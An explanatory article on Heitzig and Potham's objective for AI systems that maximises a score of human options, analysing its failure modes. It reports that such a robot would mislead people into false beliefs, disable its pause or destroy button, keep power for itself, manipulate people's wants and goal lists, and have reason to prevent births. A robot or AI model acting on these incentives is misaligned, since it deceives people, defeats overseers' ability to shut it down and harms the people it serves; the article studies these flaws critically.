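The score can also favour a menu so long that people often choose the wrong item. Heitzig and Potham point out that their robot, unlike one maximising empowerment, won't overwhelm people with options, because people choose less accurately from a long menu. But if someone is 20 times as likely to pick the item they want as any particular other item, the best menu by the paper's formula has about 19 items. The person then gets what they want only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent from a menu of five. The longer menu scores higher because its *X* is about 5.3, compared with 3.5 for the shorter one.

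### False beliefs and off switches

Changing what people believe can raise this score, although changing what they want doesn't. Heitzig and Potham give an example in which two people each choose whether to cooperate. The table shows each person's chance of attaining their goal and the resulting score, with ζ = 2 and ξ = 1.

| What they do | Chances of success | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both defect | 1/6 each | −72 |
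| One cooperates, the other defects | 1/3 for the cooperator, 1 for the defector | −10 |
| Both cooperate | 3/4 each | −3.6 |

Each person does better by cooperating if they expect the other to defect, and by defecting if they expect the other to cooperate. So if both have correct beliefs, one cooperates and the other defects. The robot can get a higher score by making each believe the other will defect, so that both cooperate.

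A different aggregation rule wouldn't remove this incentive, because the sum, the product and the minimum of the two chances are all highest when both cooperate. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the better result might justify the deception. They also propose a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts. Without such a penalty, someone who would have been certain to succeed has only a three-in-four chance and doesn't know that the robot has misled them.

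The objective can also give the robot a reason to disable its own off switch. In another example, a person has 100 options with the robot's help and fewer without it. The robot can enable a pause button and a destroy button, each of which adds one option. If the person has a 1 per cent chance of pressing each button at every step, the robot nearly always enables the pause button but never the destroy button, because one extra option isn't worth the risk of permanently losing the robot's help. If the chance of pressing the destroy button is only 0.1 per cent, the robot enables it as long as the person would have at least about 92 options without the robot.

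In the 2026 paper's version of the example, Heitzig and Potham find that the robot also disables the pause button if it expects the person to press it more than about once in eleven steps. The robot relies on its own model to estimate how much it helps. A robot that overestimates its usefulness is therefore more likely to disable the button, even though people most need the button to work in that case.

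The same reasoning makes the robot reluctant to let people give up their own options. In the 2025 paper's example, the robot can provide a pill that would put someone in a permanent coma. For a person with 100 options, it provides the pill only if the chance of their taking it is below about one in a million at each step. Few people would object to that, but the calculation doesn't depend on whether the choice is unwise. The robot might show the same reluctance if someone wanted to take a lifelong vow or move somewhere with no way back.

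The score doesn't count the robot's own power. Suppose the robot finds boxes of ten switches, and people can read the labels on only four in each box. It hands over those four and opens the next box, because handing over the other six would take time and help nobody. The person gains power with every box, but the robot gains more because it keeps six switches.

### Which goals, and whose

A system with this objective can't gain by making people's goals easier, but it may gain from a different list of possible goals. Suppose someone who can have tea or coffee has two options. If tea in each of fifteen cups counts as a separate goal, the same person has sixteen options and three more bits of power. Heitzig and Potham warn of this kind of distortion, since some goals come in many more variations than others. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that a companion manuscript studies how the choice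 of goals can be gamed under this type of objective.

One fix is to treat every state in the robot's model of the world as a possible goal, so nobody has to list goals separately. But then the count depends on how much detail the model contains. A model that distinguishes fifteen cups still gives a tea drinker more options than a model that treats them as identical.

In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham also consider letting the robot learn what people want and give more weight to the goals they probably have. This would make the robot more useful, since it could concentrate on options that people care about. But it also brings back the original problem, because the robot can gain by changing what people want, and it can gain more when the weights follow those wants more closely. Suppose a person might have any of ten goals and can attain only two of them. With equal weights that add up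 to 1, the weighted count is 0.2. If the robot persuades the person to want only the two attainable goals, and updates the weights to match, the count rises to 1.

The objective also needs a list of people. Heitzig and Potham expect disputes about population ethics and about who counts as human, as with other approaches. Their formula takes the list as given, which causes a problem if the robot can influence who is on it. Each person's contribution is negative, so adding a person always lowers the score, however many options that person has. For example, two people with 100 options each give a total score of −0.02, and adding a child who grows up to have 100 options lowers it to −0.03.

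A robot would therefore have a reason to prevent births if it could affect them, and to narrow the definition of a human if it could affect that. Killing people wouldn't raise its score as long as the dead stay on the list, because a person with no choices contributes −1. Averaging over the people on the list would remove the automatic penalty for births, but dropping someone with few options would still raise the score. Under the current formula, the highest possible score is zero, and if everyone's number of options is finite, the robot can reach it only when the list is empty.
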